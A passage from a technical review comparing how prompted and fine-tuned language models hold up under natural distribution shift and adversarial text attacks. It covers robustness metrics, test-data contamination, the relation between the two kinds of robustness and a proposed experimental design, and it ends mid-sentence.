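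The table applies the formula to five of the six tasks. The "loss above chance" figures are new calculations from the accuracies that Nookala and colleagues published, on the assumption that all labels are equally common in each test set. Both methods had 64 examples per class.

| Task | Chance | Standard fine-tuning: relative drop | Standard fine-tuning: loss above chance | LM-BFF: relative drop | LM-BFF: loss above chance |
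|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 34.3% | 83% | 42.4% | 91% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text | 33.3% | 27.9% | 77% | 38.6% | 68% |
| MNLI, different kinds of text | 33.3% | 22.2% | 59% | 48.8% | 85% |
| RTE | 50% | 6.3% | 52% | 24.7% | 69% |
| QNLI | 50% | 22.4% | 64% | 24.4% | 63% |
| All five, from average accuracies | 43.3% | 23.6% | 71% | 36.0% | 77% |

Prompt-based few-shot learning moves ahead of standard fine-tuning on the first MNLI test set, and the two are almost level on QNLI. Standard fine-tuning keeps its lead on the other three tasks. The reversal on MNLI is uncertain because the accuracy of standard fine-tuning under attack varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Raising that accuracy by one standard deviation would reduce the loss from 77% to 28%, and lowering it by the same amount would increase the loss to 126%.

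The correction helps the other methods in the study more. Over the same five tasks, iPET loses 62% of its above-chance accuracy, PET 63% and full-data fine-tuning 66%. Few-shot standard fine-tuning therefore falls from first place to fourth out of five, while iPET and PET, which both combine several prompted models, move to the top. LM-BFF is last on both measures.

Correcting for chance accuracy also changes the measured effect of model size. On MNLI, LM-BFF had about the same relative drop in accuracy with the smallest and largest ALBERT models. But the smallest model lost all of its above-chance accuracy, falling from 52.5% to 32.9%, while the largest lost 68% of its above-chance accuracy.

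Subtracting chance accuracy also has problems. An attack can push accuracy below chance, and the formula would then give a loss of more than 100%. This would happen on QQP, the task missing from the table, where LM-BFF scored 46.2% under attack. The result is also unstable for a model that barely beats chance. On RTE, the 52% loss for standard fine-tuning is a fall of 3.6 points from a score that was 6.9 points above chance.

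Even the ranking by plain accuracy under attack depends on which tasks are averaged. Full-data fine-tuning has the highest average over the six tasks, but it ranks first only on SST-2 and RTE. On RTE it scored 73.0%, while no few-shot method exceeded 58.8%. Without RTE, the averages are 58.1% for iPET, 57.9% for PET and 56.6% for full-data fine-tuning. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the data do not establish which of the three is best under attack.

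Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found the same sensitivity within single benchmarks. An ordinary average weights every test item equally, as if the items were a random sample of what users will ask. When the researchers weighted some items more heavily, for instance to reduce the influence of groups of similar items, scores shifted by up to 10% and models moved by up to 5 places in a ranking of 14.

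Si and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 and RoBERTa shows a similar effect on HANS, a challenge set. RoBERTa-large had a much larger gap than GPT-3 (12.0 points against 2.3) but was still more accurate on HANS, at 77.1% against 75.3%. A developer expecting sentences like those in HANS would have a slight reason to choose RoBERTa-large despite its larger gap.

The raw gap is also misleading here because guessing scores higher on HANS than on MNLI. If both scores are rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3 falls from 66 to 51 and RoBERTa-large from 84 to 54. This is again a new calculation that assumes balanced labels. RoBERTa-large's loss is about twice as large as GPT-3's on this scale, compared with five times as large in the raw scores.

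Some rankings are the same whichever measure is used. On the new MRQA datasets, GPT-3 had both the smaller gap and the higher score.

### Which measure suits which decision

Someone choosing a model to deploy should compare the models' accuracy on data similar to the data they will process in use. How far that accuracy falls below in-distribution accuracy makes no difference to users.

The gap and the relative drop are more useful for judging how well an ordinary test score predicts performance under attack, as the SST-2 results of Nookala and colleagues show. LM-BFF mislabelled 6.0% of ordinary reviews and 45.9% of altered ones, while few-shot standard fine-tuning mislabelled 14.4% and 43.8%. The two models had similar error rates on the altered reviews, but a developer who had seen only the ordinary error rates would have underestimated the effect of the attack more for LM-BFF. A small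 drop is therefore a reason to trust the ordinary test score, but it does not make the model a better choice.

To find out whether a method itself makes models more robust, a researcher has to separate that effect from general skill at the task. Comparing models at equal ID scores and measuring effective robustness both do this. Both require an ID test set that is equally appropriate for all the models, which may not exist when one of them is prompted.

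*Robustness in Large Language Models* notes that the field has no unified measures of robustness. Publishing both raw scores reduces this problem because readers can then calculate the measure that suits their purpose.

### What in-distribution means for a prompted model

For in-context learning, researchers usually treat the source of the prompt examples as in-distribution, as if the examples were training data. That makes sense only if the examples affect which inputs are in-distribution for the model.

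Si and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the prompt examples has little effect on GPT-3's accuracy. On the new MRQA datasets, GPT-3 had the same reported F1 whether its examples came from the old sources or the new ones. The researchers suggest that the examples mainly specify the task. When they tested GPT-3 on answering from memory, it got 29.8% right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with examples from HotpotQA and 27.7% with examples from Natural Questions. The examples still helped somewhat, since raising their number from 2 to 64 increased accuracy on Natural Questions from 37.0% to 42.8%.

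If the examples in a prompt only specify the task, changing the test source affects fine-tuned and prompted models differently. RoBERTa is tested on data from a different source than its fine-tuning data. For GPT-3, the two groups of datasets may be equally familiar, or equally unfamiliar, from pretraining. Its 2.6-point gap is then weak evidence about robustness and may only reflect which group is harder. GPT-3's pretraining data would be a more meaningful reference, but OpenAI has not released it.

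*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of reference data can reverse a robustness ranking of image classifiers. The study compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images, and tested both on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when held-out YFCC images were used instead.

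In both cases, the models that had not trained on the ID source ranked higher. A model tends to score lower on an unfamiliar ID set, so the trend predicts a low OOD score. If the model's actual OOD score is higher, the difference counts as effective robustness, even though it results from the low prediction.

Shi and colleagues' remedy predicts the OOD score from two ID scores, x and y, one for each source of training data:

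logit(β(x, y)) = a + b₁ · logit(x) + b₂ · logit(y)

The table shows average effective robustness, in percentage points, on four shifted versions of ImageNet. LAION is another collection of captioned images. The last row uses the weight averaging that Wortsman and colleagues proposed.

| Models | ImageNet as the only ID set | Two ID sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC, zero-shot | +2.59 | +0.77 |
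| CLIP trained on LAION, zero-shot | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Published CLIP models trained on LAION, zero-shot | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| CLIP trained on LAION, fine-tuned on ImageNet, weights averaged | +8.29 | +4.68 |

Almost all the apparent robustness of zero-shot CLIP disappears. Weight averaging keeps more than half of its advantage, but Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because an averaged model's training distribution is unclear.

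CLIP is still accurate on shifted images, but these results indicate that its accuracy there came from the training data rather than the zero-shot procedure. Taori and colleagues had already found that, among accurate models, the main ones above the trend were trained on much more data than ImageNet, although some models with extra data showed no benefit.

Awadalla and colleagues used only SQuAD as the ID set, so the same effect may have raised the effective robustness of their zero-shot and in-context models. Those models were adapted to SQuAD little or not at all, which would lower their SQuAD scores and therefore the OOD scores predicted from the trend. This is less of a concern for their comparison of the two kinds of few-shot fine-tuning, since both used SQuAD examples.

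Nobody yet knows how much of the result would remain after the correction. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work, and their method requires knowing what data every model was trained on. It also assumes that the ID sources resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD tests, which would be hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web.

### Test data in the pretraining set

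Pretraining data may also include the test data, which researchers call contamination. A model can then score higher by memorizing the answers, and the effect on a robustness comparison depends on which test leaked. If pretraining included only the OOD test, the gap between the model's ID and OOD scores shrinks and the model looks more robust. If it included only the ID test, the gap grows. If it included both, both scores are too high and the gap may look normal.

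Fine-tuned models are also pretrained, so they can benefit from leaks too. The risk is greater for prompted models in most comparisons so far, because they were larger and trained on more text. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning makes a model forget leaked answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on text that included up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training set. Models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies became better at predicting the test solutions, while those pretrained on more than 10 became worse.

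If larger models behave the same way, contamination could favour prompting even when researchers prompt and fine-tune the same model. But this experiment measured how well models predicted the reference solutions, not how many problems they solved, and the largest model had only 344 million parameters.

#### Signs that prompted models had seen their tasks

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for evidence that models had trained on labelled examples of the tasks used to evaluate them. A model that has done so is not really zero-shot or few-shot, even if it never saw the test items. The paper tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets and compared results on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. The models beat the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets.

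Harder new datasets do not seem to explain this, because a fine-tuned model's accuracy showed no relation to the datasets' release dates. General improvement does not fully explain it either, because scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002.

Li and Flanigan examined 51 combinations of model and dataset in which the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model could not produce examples of the task on request. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of them. But many of the 12 models were weak. The open ones, such as GPT-J and OPT, also stayed near that baseline on older datasets, so contamination cannot be the only reason for their poor results on new ones.

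Asking a model for examples is also a loose test of whether it has seen a dataset. Text-davinci-002 could write examples for SST-2, RTE and QNLI, three of the tasks in AdvGLUE, but Li and Flanigan did not require the examples to match real ones. A model that understands sentiment analysis could invent a labelled film review without having seen SST-2.

Test data may have contaminated GPT-3's training data in Si and colleagues' study. Li and Flanigan give June 2021 as the end of the training data for text-davinci-002, a close relative of the GPT-3 version in that study. HANS and PAWS had been public since 2019. AdvGLUE came out later in 2021, but its altered sentences derive from GLUE items that had been online for years.

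#### How much contamination changes a score

Test items that leak into a model's pretraining data do not always raise its score. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the pretraining data of seven models for text that overlapped with 13 benchmarks. They estimated the benefit as a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the items without overlap. For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimate was 18% on the coding test HumanEval and 25% on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On COPA and the social-reasoning test SIQA, they found overlap in up to about half of the items but no significant benefit.

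Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates that 52% of Natural Questions was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) also finds that contamination does not raise scores uniformly, and that larger models seem to benefit more from it. These studies cannot fully separate the effects of memorization and difficulty, because items that appear online may also be easier.

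Experiments that control the leak avoid this problem. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, a 2025 study of machine translation, researchers deliberately contaminated the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and the larger models were more sensitive to even a single copy. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, invented 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which was right. Singh fine-tuned one copy of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another copy on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on every task. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25%.

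The gain was almost as large when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points). This matters for adversarial tests because many adversarial examples are rewordings of public test items with the same correct label. A model that has memorized the original item's label could resist the attack through memorization alone.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite. When pretraining included about 100 copies of the MATH test set, their models solved far more of the original problems, but the whole gain disappeared when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed. Their models had to reproduce long solutions word for word, while Singh's only had to link a task to one of four answers. Classification tests such as SST-2 are more like Singh's tasks in this respect, though neither study tested adversarial examples.

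A model can also benefit when its training data contains none of the test items it is scored on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for problems that matched a test item in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in the coding test MBPP. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the matches they found for another coding test, CodeForces, and a smaller share for MBPP.

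They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on such duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related test, but Olmo 3 scored so close to chance there that a small gain could have gone undetected. When duplicates were as rare as in real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on problems that were only similar in topic brought no such gain.

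A model whose pretraining data include many problems of the same type as a benchmark's is close to in-distribution on that benchmark, even if its developers removed every copied item. This makes it harder to separate contamination from ordinary familiarity with a type of problem.

#### Current models and newer tests

Newer models still have this problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four recent base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test items from memory, including 96% of the problems in HumanEval with their solutions and 85% of the questions in the science test OpenBookQA with their answers.

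When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, this model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points. The correction may be too harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. It may also be too lenient, because it counts only exact matches. The 20 benchmarks included DROP, one of the OOD datasets that Awadalla and colleagues used, but none of the challenge or attack sets from the prompting debate. The four models reproduced 1.9 to 3.3% of DROP.

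Tests written after a model's training cutoff are one way to avoid leaks, but comparisons of older and newer items have given mixed results. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of events. Their accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on events settled before their cutoff, and the ranking of models on all questions correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on leak-free questions. Forecasting is an extreme case, since any news report from before the cutoff can reveal the answer.

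In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did as well or better on items whose sources were newer than their cutoff, but the samples for the newest models were tiny, with only three such items for GPT-5.4. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover published research findings, also shows no consistent advantage for older tasks after adjusting for difficulty.

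A recent test may still contain material that a model saw in training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that a model's data cutoff usually refers to pretraining, and that developers may add newer data in later stages of training. Any test published before a model's release could therefore have leaked. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also warns that new text can repeat old material.

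Most of the tests used in the debate over prompting, including HANS, PAWS and the shifted versions of SQuAD, are old enough that they could be in the pretraining data of a model trained today.

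## Whether robustness to natural shift and robustness to attack are the same property

Robustness to natural shift and robustness to attack are different properties by definition, but a model that has one may also have the other. The more often this happens, the more researchers can use evidence about one to fill gaps in the evidence about the other. This matters for prompting because the case for it rests mainly on tests of natural shift, and the two main studies of attacks disagree.

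### The two definitions

Natural-shift accuracy is a model's average accuracy on a fixed new source of data:

natural-shift accuracy = E_{(x, y) ~ Q} [ 1{f(x) = y} ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and f(x) is the model's answer. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Q is the new source, such as Amazon reviews, and E is the average over inputs from that source.

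Adversarial accuracy starts with inputs from a source D, usually the ID source, and takes the worst result among the changes an attacker is allowed to make:

adversarial accuracy = E_{(x, y) ~ D} [ min_{x′ ∈ S(x)} 1{f(x′) = y} ]

S(x) is the set of allowed versions of x, including x itself. For the review "No reason to watch it.", it might contain every version with one word replaced by a synonym. The minimum is 1 only if the model gets all of these versions right, so a single failure makes the review count as wrong.

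Q does not depend on the model, so every model is tested on the same Amazon reviews. Under attack, the version x′ that causes a failure can differ between models. The survey by Li and colleagues treats both cases as a change in the input distribution, which is accurate if each attacked model has its own distribution. According to the survey, researchers usually score an adaptive attack by the share of predictions it flips and the number of queries it needs.

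A natural-shift score applies only to the distribution Q on which it was measured. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage can disappear when the same type of shift becomes slightly stronger.

An adversarial score depends on S(x) and on how hard the attacker searches it. Adding versions to S(x) can lower adversarial accuracy but never raise it. A real attack usually searches only part of S(x), so it may miss failures and make the model look more robust than it is. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe such overestimates as a key problem in the field and call for adaptive attacks where their standard attacks may have missed failures.

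Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. In the fact-checking study by Leite and colleagues, one model's accuracy was 62.3% on average and 1.0% in the worst case.

### An example with opposite rankings

Suppose two models each label 100 film reviews, their ID data, and 100 restaurant reviews. An attacker then alters the film reviews.

| Number correct out of 100 | Model P | Model F |
|---|---|---|
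| Film reviews | 90 | 94 |
| Restaurant reviews | 88 | 82 |
| Film reviews under attack | 45 | 59 |

The attacker flips 45 of model P's correct answers and 35 of model F's. Model P is more accurate under natural shift, by 88 to 82, and model F is more accurate under attack, by 59 to 45. Relative drops in accuracy rank the models the same way. On restaurant reviews, model P loses 2.2% of its accuracy and model F loses 12.8%, but under attack model P loses 50% and model F loses 37.2%. Being more robust to natural shift therefore doesn't imply being more robust to attack, or the reverse.

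This could happen if model F has learned that certain directors' names predict good reviews. The names don't help with restaurant reviews, but an attacker who may only swap synonyms cannot remove them. Model P might rely on opinion words, which are useful for both film and restaurant reviews but have many synonyms for the attacker to try.

Robustness to attack guarantees robustness to natural shift in one special case, when every text in the new source is an allowed version of some ID text. A model that is right on every allowed version is then also right on the new source. *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) cites a theoretical result of this type by Yi and colleagues, which covers new distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution. Such guarantees do not cover most of the natural shifts in the prompting debate, because swapping a few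 synonyms cannot turn, for example, a film review into a kettle review.

### Borderline cases

A score on a static adversarial set follows the first formula, where Q is a collection of inputs that fooled older models. Scores on such a set can rise very quickly as models improve. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among highly accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A.

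The same thing happened with Swag, a text dataset built with a similar filter. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later BERT scored 86%, about the same as a human expert.

A human-written adversarial test is adaptive for the model its writers are trying to fool, but static for any later model. For ANLI (Adversarial NLI), people wrote sentence pairs in several rounds to fool the models of the time. They wrote new text instead of altering an existing input, so even then there was no defined S(x) and no way to tell whether they had found the worst case.

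A typo can be a natural shift or an attack, depending on who chooses it. Suppose there are 20 possible typos in a review and one of them flips the model's answer. A careless writer who makes one typo at random will cause the error 5% of the time, whereas an attacker can cause it every time. Robustness to artificial errors also may not carry over to real ones. Taori and colleagues cite a study by Belinkov and Bisk that found limited transfer between artificial and natural changes to single words.

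The reverse case is a worst-case test made from natural data. Taori and colleagues used sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each set. The images were unaltered, but the score follows the second formula, with the neighbouring frames as S(x).

### Evidence from images

Taori and colleagues also measured how well robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. The artificial changes were 38 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, and four attacks that made tiny changes to the pixels. The table shows how robustness to these changes correlates with effective robustness on four natural test sets.

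| Natural test set | Robustness to corruptions | Robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, a close imitation of ImageNet | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet, household objects in varied scenes | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Robustness to attack barely predicted natural robustness on the first two sets, and predicted it only weakly on the video frames.

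The link was stronger on the worst-frame tests, where models trained to resist attacks were on average 6.7 points above the trend on one video dataset and 4.9 points above on the other. Whether a test takes an average or a minimum may therefore matter more than whether someone altered the images. However, this training also lowered ordinary accuracy. Versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the standard version on the worst frames of the two datasets.

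The benefits of training against attacks also carried over somewhat to ordinary average accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one model trained this way was 22.7 points above the trend and 5.7 points more accurate than the same model without that training.

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between natural and adversarial robustness among models with the same architecture. Training against attacks improved adversarial robustness, while pretraining on more data or without labels improved natural robustness.

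CLIP, the closest image counterpart to a prompted language model, is robust to natural shift but not to attack. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot use shrank the accuracy gap between ImageNet and naturally shifted images by up to 75%. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP is not robust to attacks or artificial changes, and suggests that overlap between its training and test data explains part of its natural robustness. Training on similar images would help CLIP with sketches or household photographs, but there is no reason to expect it to stop an attacker who searches for the model's errors.

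### Evidence from text

Gokhale and colleagues tested whether methods meant to improve OOD accuracy also help against altered text. They trained RoBERTa for natural language inference on SNLI and BERT for question answering on Natural Questions. Besides ordinary training, they tried adding other datasets, adding automatically altered copies of the training examples, using a method that discourages shortcuts, and keeping only the 10% of examples hardest to solve by shortcuts.

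The "altered" columns give average accuracy on ID test inputs after changes such as swapping letters or substituting synonyms. The question-answering figures count only exact matches with the correct answer.

| Training | Inference: ID | Inference: OOD | Inference: altered | Questions: ID | Questions: OOD | Questions: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | 89.6 | 61.7 | 79.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 | 59.5 |
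| Several datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 80.0 | 65.1 | 42.7 | 61.0 |
| One dataset plus altered copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 60.5 |
| Shortcuts discouraged | 81.8 | 63.4 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 60.6 |
| Hardest 10% only | 62.6 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 49.6 | 21.4 | 47.4 |

In natural language inference, training on only the hardest examples raised OOD accuracy by 4 points and lowered accuracy on altered text by more than 15, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. The entire OOD gain came from HANS, and the average over the other seven tests fell slightly. The filtered model got better at avoiding the HANS shortcuts, which is different from handling a new source of text. It also scored slightly higher on altered text than on ordinary SNLI, so its low score on altered text reflects weak performance on the task in general. An adaptive attack needed almost as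 many queries to fool it as to fool the ordinary model (51.1 against 53.6).

The question-answering results are more relevant to natural shift, because the OOD data were six existing datasets on subjects such as medicine and film plots. Three of the four methods moved OOD accuracy and accuracy on altered text in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Adding datasets raised accuracy by 9.8 points on OOD data but only 1.4 on altered text. Methods designed to resist small disturbances can fail to help with natural shift, as Awadalla and colleagues found with RXF and FreeLB.

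Gokhale and colleagues also report a positive correlation between OOD and adversarial accuracy among handwritten-digit classifiers. The classifiers were trained on different amounts of data, and more data can improve both scores even if they are not otherwise related.

Studies of larger language models have reached different conclusions. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mixtral-8x7b. They tested robustness to attack on AdvGLUE++ and on PromptRobust, which mainly alters the instruction instead of the text to be classified. They tested OOD robustness on 300 product reviews from the online shop Flipkart and 100 medical cases from the DDXPlus dataset.

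Researchers measured the accuracy of Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mixtral on attack and OOD benchmarks, both with no defence and with methods in which the model first cleans up or rewrites the input. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to run from 0 to 1, fitted a line to the attack and OOD scores, and used its slope as their correlation coefficient. The coefficient was neutral for Llama2-7b, negative for Llama2-13b and positive for Mixtral.

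These coefficients are weak evidence because each benchmark had only three or four scores per model. Cleaning up the input lowered Llama2-13b's accuracy on PromptRobust from 77.4% to 58.3% but raised it on Flipkart from 75.7% to 80.5%, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the PromptRobust result strongly affected their conclusion. The neutral coefficient for Llama2-7b may depend on a misprint. The results list its accuracy on DDXPlus after rewriting as 60% and its recall as 16%, but the two figures are equal for every other model and method on that dataset.

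A much larger comparison, *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), tested 121 language models and found a strong correlation between attack and OOD scores (0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.83). However, it did not adjust for accuracy on ordinary text, and a model that is better at a task will tend to score higher on both tests. A new calculation from the published figures gives a correlation of 0.52 among the 20 models with the best overall scores, though some decline is normal when the models are more alike.

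Their attack and OOD tests are also more similar than their names imply, because both used altered text. The attack test used the static sets AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. The OOD test used sentiment texts that were rewritten in styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English, or had typos added. The correlation therefore covers neither adaptive attacks nor natural shifts.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, adjusted for ordinary accuracy. They used few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning with LoRA to train OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion weights on either MNLI or SNLI. At many points during training, they tested each model on seven other inference datasets and calculated its effective robustness on each dataset, using a trend fitted to its own training runs.

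They then correlated these values for each pair of the seven OOD datasets, which included natural shifts as well as HANS, PAWS and ANLI. The same pair could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and they found no consistent effect of model size or training dataset. A model's robustness on one OOD dataset was therefore not a reliable guide to its robustness on another.

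The largest models in the study ranked in opposite orders on SciTail and ANLI, much like models P and F. After training on 128 SNLI examples, OPT-30B scored 96.1% on SNLI and OLMo2-32B 98.0%. On SciTail, which consists of sentence pairs from science questions, OPT led by 76.8% to 60.7%. On ANLI, which consists of human-written adversarial pairs, OLMo2 led by 65.4% to 53.0%. ANLI is a static set, so its pairs were not written to fool either of these models, and the researchers were unsure whether either had seen the test data in pretraining.

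### Whether the two have a common cause

*Robustness in Large Language Models* names reliance on spurious correlations as a cause of failure both on OOD data and under attack. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction will make errors on text from a source where people use the word differently, and an attacker can exploit the same shortcut. The survey by Li and colleagues adds that attackers who can inspect a model's weights tend to change such features, because the model's gradients (which show how each part of the input affects the error) help locate them. If reliance on these shortcuts is the main cause of both failures, reducing it should improve both kinds of robustness.

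Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that relying on a shortcut can make a model harder to attack. They study a linear model with weights θ, which learns to keep its error low while an attacker changes the input by up to ε. For normally distributed data, its expected loss is:

adversarial loss = (1 − 2/π) · σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖)²

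σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, measured in a way that depends on the type of attack. To reduce the loss, the model can make fewer ordinary errors or use smaller weights.

Suppose a review's rating always equals x₁, the amount of praise it contains, and that in the training data x₂, the director's fame, always equals x₁. One model predicts x₁ and another predicts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. Both have zero error on unperturbed training data. If an attacker can move the inputs by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, it can shift the first prediction by ε but the second by only 0.71ε. Training against this attack therefore favours the second model, which uses the director's fame. On restaurant reviews, where x₂ is always 0, that model predicts only half the correct rating.

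The result depends on the type of attack. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once, both predictions can move by ε, and using the shortcut has no benefit. The shortcut helps again if it varies over a larger range than the real signal, because the same ε then disturbs it less.

Experiments on images supported the theory. Moayeri and colleagues used five benchmarks to test 20 models trained to resist attacks, and found that these models relied more on image backgrounds than ordinary models did. Backgrounds often predict the object in training photographs but not in new ones. When such a correlation also held in the test data, relying on it improved accuracy under attack.

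Later work suggests this trade-off is not universal. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained a classifier, altered its training data to mislead it, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. The second classifier did better than the first on data where the shortcut no longer worked, when the shortcut had been only moderately reliable in training and the attack could change every feature at once. The benefit remained with a highly reliable shortcut if the real signal was easier to learn. These results come from a mathematical model and simulated data.

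A shortcut harms a model under natural shift if the correlation it relies on doesn't hold in the new source, and under attack if the attacker can easily change the feature. In the earlier example, the correlation with directors' names breaks in a new source, but an attacker can't easily change the names. If prompting makes a model rely less on the quirks of one source, it should help with natural shift. Whether it also helps against attacks depends on how easily an attacker can change the features the model uses instead.

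## Experiments that would separate the explanations

The studies so far don't settle whether prompting itself causes the robustness that some researchers measured, or whether any benefit extends to adversarial attacks as well as natural distribution shift. One experiment could answer both questions by adapting the same pretrained model in five ways and testing every version on the same four kinds of text.

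### The design

Suppose the task is sentiment analysis and the labelled examples are film reviews. The researchers start from a single checkpoint of an open model, which rules out the main objection to comparing GPT-3 with RoBERTa. The model must accept long prompts and be large enough for in-context learning, which barely worked in OPT models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They then repeat the experiment with other model sizes and families to see whether the result depends on the model.

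They adapt the model in five ways. Each row below changes one main thing from the row above.

| Procedure | Change from the row above | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning with a new head | – | – |
| Standard fine-tuning with the head fitted first | The head no longer starts at random | Whether a random head does the damage |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | The pretrained output layer replaces the head | Whether matching the pretraining task helps |
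| In-context learning | The weights stay fixed | Whether changing the weights reduces robustness |
| Zero-shot prompting | The labelled examples are gone | Whether examples from one source do harm |

All five versions should receive the review in the same template; otherwise the input would change along with the output layer. The head should have one layer, because the extra randomly initialized layer in RoBERTa's usual head caused much of its weakness under attack.

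One experiment varies the number of labelled examples from 0 to the full training set, with intermediate sizes of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. At each size, every procedure that uses examples gets the same random samples. This tests whether robustness falls as the number of examples from one source grows, and whether prompts stop helping beyond some training size. In-context learning can be tested only up to the number of examples that fit in the prompt.

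Each version then labels ID and OOD reviews, both in their original form and under attack. The OOD reviews should come from several natural sources, since robustness on one OOD dataset is a poor predictor of robustness on another. Challenge sets such as HANS should be scored separately.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. Raman and colleagues ran the first three procedures on one RoBERTa model, with fresh attacks and OOD tests, but did not attack OOD text or test the other two procedures. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* included no attacks, but it gave both methods the same 1 to 1,024 strings and compared each at its best setting. For in-context learning, that included repeating the examples up to 16 times in the prompt. According to the paper, equal data does not mean equal computation, because fine-tuning requires heavy computation during training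 and in-context learning requires it at every use.

In the largest partial version of this experiment, which used images, Li and colleagues adapted one pretrained model with seven fine-tuning procedures and ran about 2,100 attack tests and 2,000 OOD tests. The procedures differed greatly in how well they combined ordinary accuracy with accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best scored 0.21 on the study's measure of this trade-off and the worst scored 0.06. OOD accuracy was similar for all the procedures except the one that trained only the head. This suggests that the choice of procedure can matter more for robustness to attacks than for OOD robustness. However, the attack tests and the OOD tests used different datasets, so the two effects cannot be compared directly.

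Researchers have studied in-context learning under attack the least. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes it as relatively underexplored in theory and examines whether a model trained to resist attacks during pretraining stays resistant when it learns new tasks from ordinary examples in a prompt.

### The quantity to measure

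Let A stand for accuracy, and compare prompt-based fine-tuning with a new head at equal accuracy on ordinary ID text. The prompt advantage on natural shift is N, the prompt advantage under attack is K, and the quantity of interest is their difference:

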